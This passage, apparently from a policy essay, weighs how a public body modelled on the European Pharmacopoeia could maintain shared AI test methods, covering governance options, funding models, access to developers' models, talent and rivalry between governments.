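The joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, SC 42, has a wider membership, with both the United States and China taking part, whereas China is not in the International Network. It also has an established procedure for reaching agreement. But it produces documents and doesn't store a frozen model, and its standards are normally due for review only every five years. A test like Humanity's Last Exam would have gone from hard to obsolete between two reviews.

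Relatively few SC 42 projects have focused on measurement, according to a NIST finding quoted in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that NIST commissioned. Lane adds that AI standards will often trail the technology, and that there is no shared way to measure whether a standard has increased innovation or trust. She proposes evaluating each standard like any other policy, by comparing what happens with it and without it. Nobody has run that comparison for medicines either, and the evidence on shared reference standards is thin. A maintainer of AI tests could do it cheaply by giving the shared method to half the participants in a joint exercise and comparing the spread of the two groups' scores.

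Non-profits can move faster. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, runs the MLPerf tests of computing speed and a safety benchmark whose official prompts are kept hidden. Together, MLCommons, the AI Verify Foundation and the teams behind Inspect Evals and Every Eval Ever already do several of the jobs a maintainer would have.

The AI groups cannot require a developer to accept a result, and a group that depends on company members may hesitate to publish a method that embarrasses one of them. The US Pharmacopeia is also a private non-profit, but the law requires drug companies to meet its standards.

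### A new treaty

OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the most powerful AI systems and test whether they meet safety standards. That is a much bigger job than maintaining test methods, because inspectors need the right to enter a company's premises, which the Pharmacopoeia has never had.

The Council of Europe, which runs the Pharmacopoeia, already has an AI treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. The treaty requires governments to assess and manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't set up a laboratory or contain test methods. A protocol could add them, much as the 1964 convention gave its members a common pharmacopoeia. The Council has experience with adoption procedures, deadlines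 and comparison studies, but almost none with AI models.

Any treaty has the disadvantage of being slow. The Pharmacopoeia's first edition came five years after its convention, even though the convention was applied provisionally. At that pace, a treaty signed in 2027 would produce its first official AI tests in 2032. It therefore makes more sense for a treaty to take over methods that testers already use than to start from nothing.

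### Why medicine testing has customers

An organisation that maintains shared test methods needs users as well as a mandate, and in medicine the law supplies the users. Benamouzig and Carpenter call this arrangement approval regulation in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study Microsoft published. A company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the state can then refuse to let the product go further. They write that a new molecule earns nothing until a regulator authorises it, so this requirement supports a vast worldwide system of experiments. They trace the system to scientific progress, demand from the public and the market for information about products, and political pressure after particular crises.

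The study's abstract contains no conclusion for AI. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, comes closer in an interview for Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. He argues that without the FDA's veto there would still be a market for drugs, but there would be fewer randomised trials and weaker evidence, and people would know less about the drugs and have less confidence in them. He would like public debate to focus more on confidence and less on the trade-off between speed and safety.

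A maintainer of AI tests can make a commercial argument for them as well as a safety one. A hospital choosing between two AI systems can't easily tell which works better, just as a patient can't tell from one recovery whether a pill works. A trusted score would help the better product sell. But a developer that expects to score badly has no reason to pay for the test, so voluntary demand would come mainly from those that expect to do well.

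*Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published by Microsoft, draws lessons for AI from this study and seven others on fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. It concludes that testing has to be rigorous about what it measures and why, standardised in how testers carry it out, and clear about how the results should affect decisions. Strict testing before release gives strong assurance, but it is expensive and slow to adapt, and early design choices are hard to undo. Microsoft also sees merit in more flexible rules for each use of AI. It sells AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about early choices is fair, since the Pharmacopoeia's rabbit test took years to remove.

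Carpenter (2024) warned that drug-style approval would fit the most advanced AI models poorly if regulators applied it in a simple way. The regulated product is hard to define, because a model can change after release and behaves differently with different tools. Some possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put a probability on them. Both difficulties affect licensing more than the maintenance of shared test methods and reference tools. A maintainer can publish a sound way to measure how well a model solves cybersecurity tasks without deciding how dangerous a given score is, but it needs to specify which model and tools the result covers.

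### Four ways to pay

The Pharmacopoeia gets almost all its money from customers and about 4% from member states. AI testing could not rely on the same mix of funding today, because its reference materials would not run out. A laboratory uses up a €79 vial and orders another, but a tester who has downloaded a frozen model never needs to buy it again and can share it with others.

A maintainer could instead sell services, such as proficiency tests (as the EDQM does), runs on a sealed test set, or help with a faulty set-up. But each run on a sealed test reveals a little about the hidden questions, so a maintainer paid per run would have a financial incentive to overuse its own test.

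Suppose a small maintainer costs €10 million a year, about as much as Congress allowed for CAISI's expansion. Each hypothetical arrangement in the table would raise that sum.

| Source | Arrangement | Income lost if one payer drops out |
|---|---|---|
| State grants | 10 governments pay €1 million each | 10% |
| Sales to users | 2,000 testers pay €5,000 each | 0.05% |
| Levy on developers | 5 equal developers pay 0.02% of their combined €50 billion revenue | 20%, though they can't lawfully refuse |
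| Philanthropy | 2 foundations pay €5 million each | 50% |

Sales give the most independence, since no single customer provides much of the income, but finding 2,000 customers would be difficult. If all 290 members of NIST's consortium paid €5,000, they would raise €1.45 million. To cover 96% of the budget, the share that the Pharmacopoeia's customers cover, each would have to pay about €33,000 a year. Joining a consortium is also weak evidence that an organisation would pay anything. AI testing probably doesn't have enough paying users yet, but the EU's high-risk rules could create many more from December 2027 if companies or their assessors need test results to show that they comply.

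A levy on AI developers would raise money without waiting for customers, much as the FDA and the EMA charge companies for reviewing their medicines. The danger is that a few rich developers would come to see the maintainer as theirs. Giving them no vote, as the Pharmacopoeia does with its paying customers, would work here too. A levy also needs a law, and the White House accord is voluntary.

Philanthropy suits the first few years because a foundation can pay for a trial before any government has agreed to it. But foundations usually prefer starting new projects to keeping old ones running, and nearly all of this job is maintenance. Governments would therefore have to pay most of the cost at first. If ten governments shared it, €1 million each would be a small sum, which suggests that money is a lesser obstacle than deciding who is in charge.

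### Developers hold the models, the computers and the talent

One objection is that a public maintainer could never keep up, because developers control access to the models and can offer far higher salaries. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads, an annual budget of $10 million would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing.

Drug companies have much the same advantages. Carpenter points out that companies, not the FDA, carry out clinical trials. Manufacturers also supply much of what the EDQM works with. The EDQM needs a good test, enough staff to notice when the companies' data look odd, and a rule that the official result counts, but it doesn't have to be better than the companies at making antibodies.

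Microsoft, Google and xAI have also agreed to let CAISI and the UK institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The agencies will assess the models' safeguards as well. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a result may be less willing to give access next time.

Medicines are easier to check in this respect, because an official laboratory can buy the tablets from a pharmacy and the manufacturer can't alter them afterwards. A tester who uses an online model can't be sure that it is the version customers get, or that the developer won't recognise the test. The AI Act partly addresses this problem in Europe by giving the Commission the power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. A maintainer could also require the developer to supply a checksum of the weights,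 so that anyone with access to them could later confirm which version was tested.

The shortage of talent is harder to fix. Experts seconded from developers would know the most about elicitation but also have the most reason to prefer a test that suits their employer. Retired or academic experts have fewer conflicts of interest but may not know the newest models. A maintainer could let developers' experts propose methods but allow only public institutes to vote on them, as the Pharmacopoeia does with industry chemists.

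### Rival governments and the veto

Governments compete over AI in a way they don't over paracetamol. A state that expects its companies to lead may not want a common test that shows otherwise, and under the Pharmacopoeia's rules it could block one with a single vote. Lane notes that governments can also use technical standards as trade barriers. China is not in the Network, so any text the Network adopted would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

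Rivalry does not always prevent technical agreement. Greece and Turkey, for example, both sit on the European Pharmacopoeia Commission. A maintainer of shared AI tests could start, as the Pharmacopoeia's founders did, with matters on which no government has a standard to defend. Few governments have a position on how software should extract an answer from a model's output, or on how many times a test should be repeated to produce a score. Governments would find it much harder to agree on pass marks for dangerous abilities, but each could set its own, provided the measurements were comparable.

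Unanimity is also easier in a small group. If each member had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a text, a group of ten would adopt about 60% of its texts, and a group of 39 about 14%. The Network's ten members have already agreed on one guide, though it was easy to accept because it leaves most choices to the evaluator. The Network could adopt binding details by a three-quarters majority, but an outvoted government could ignore them, since no treaty obliges it to comply.

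Countries that won't accept joint voting could copy the Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group. NIST and a European body could agree on common AI tests and adopt them separately. Each would keep its own copy of the reference models and marked answers, and run the other's checks once a year. China could join later without signing a treaty or sending its models abroad. The two sets of references could still drift apart, as the two heparin units did, and the yearly checks would have to catch that early.
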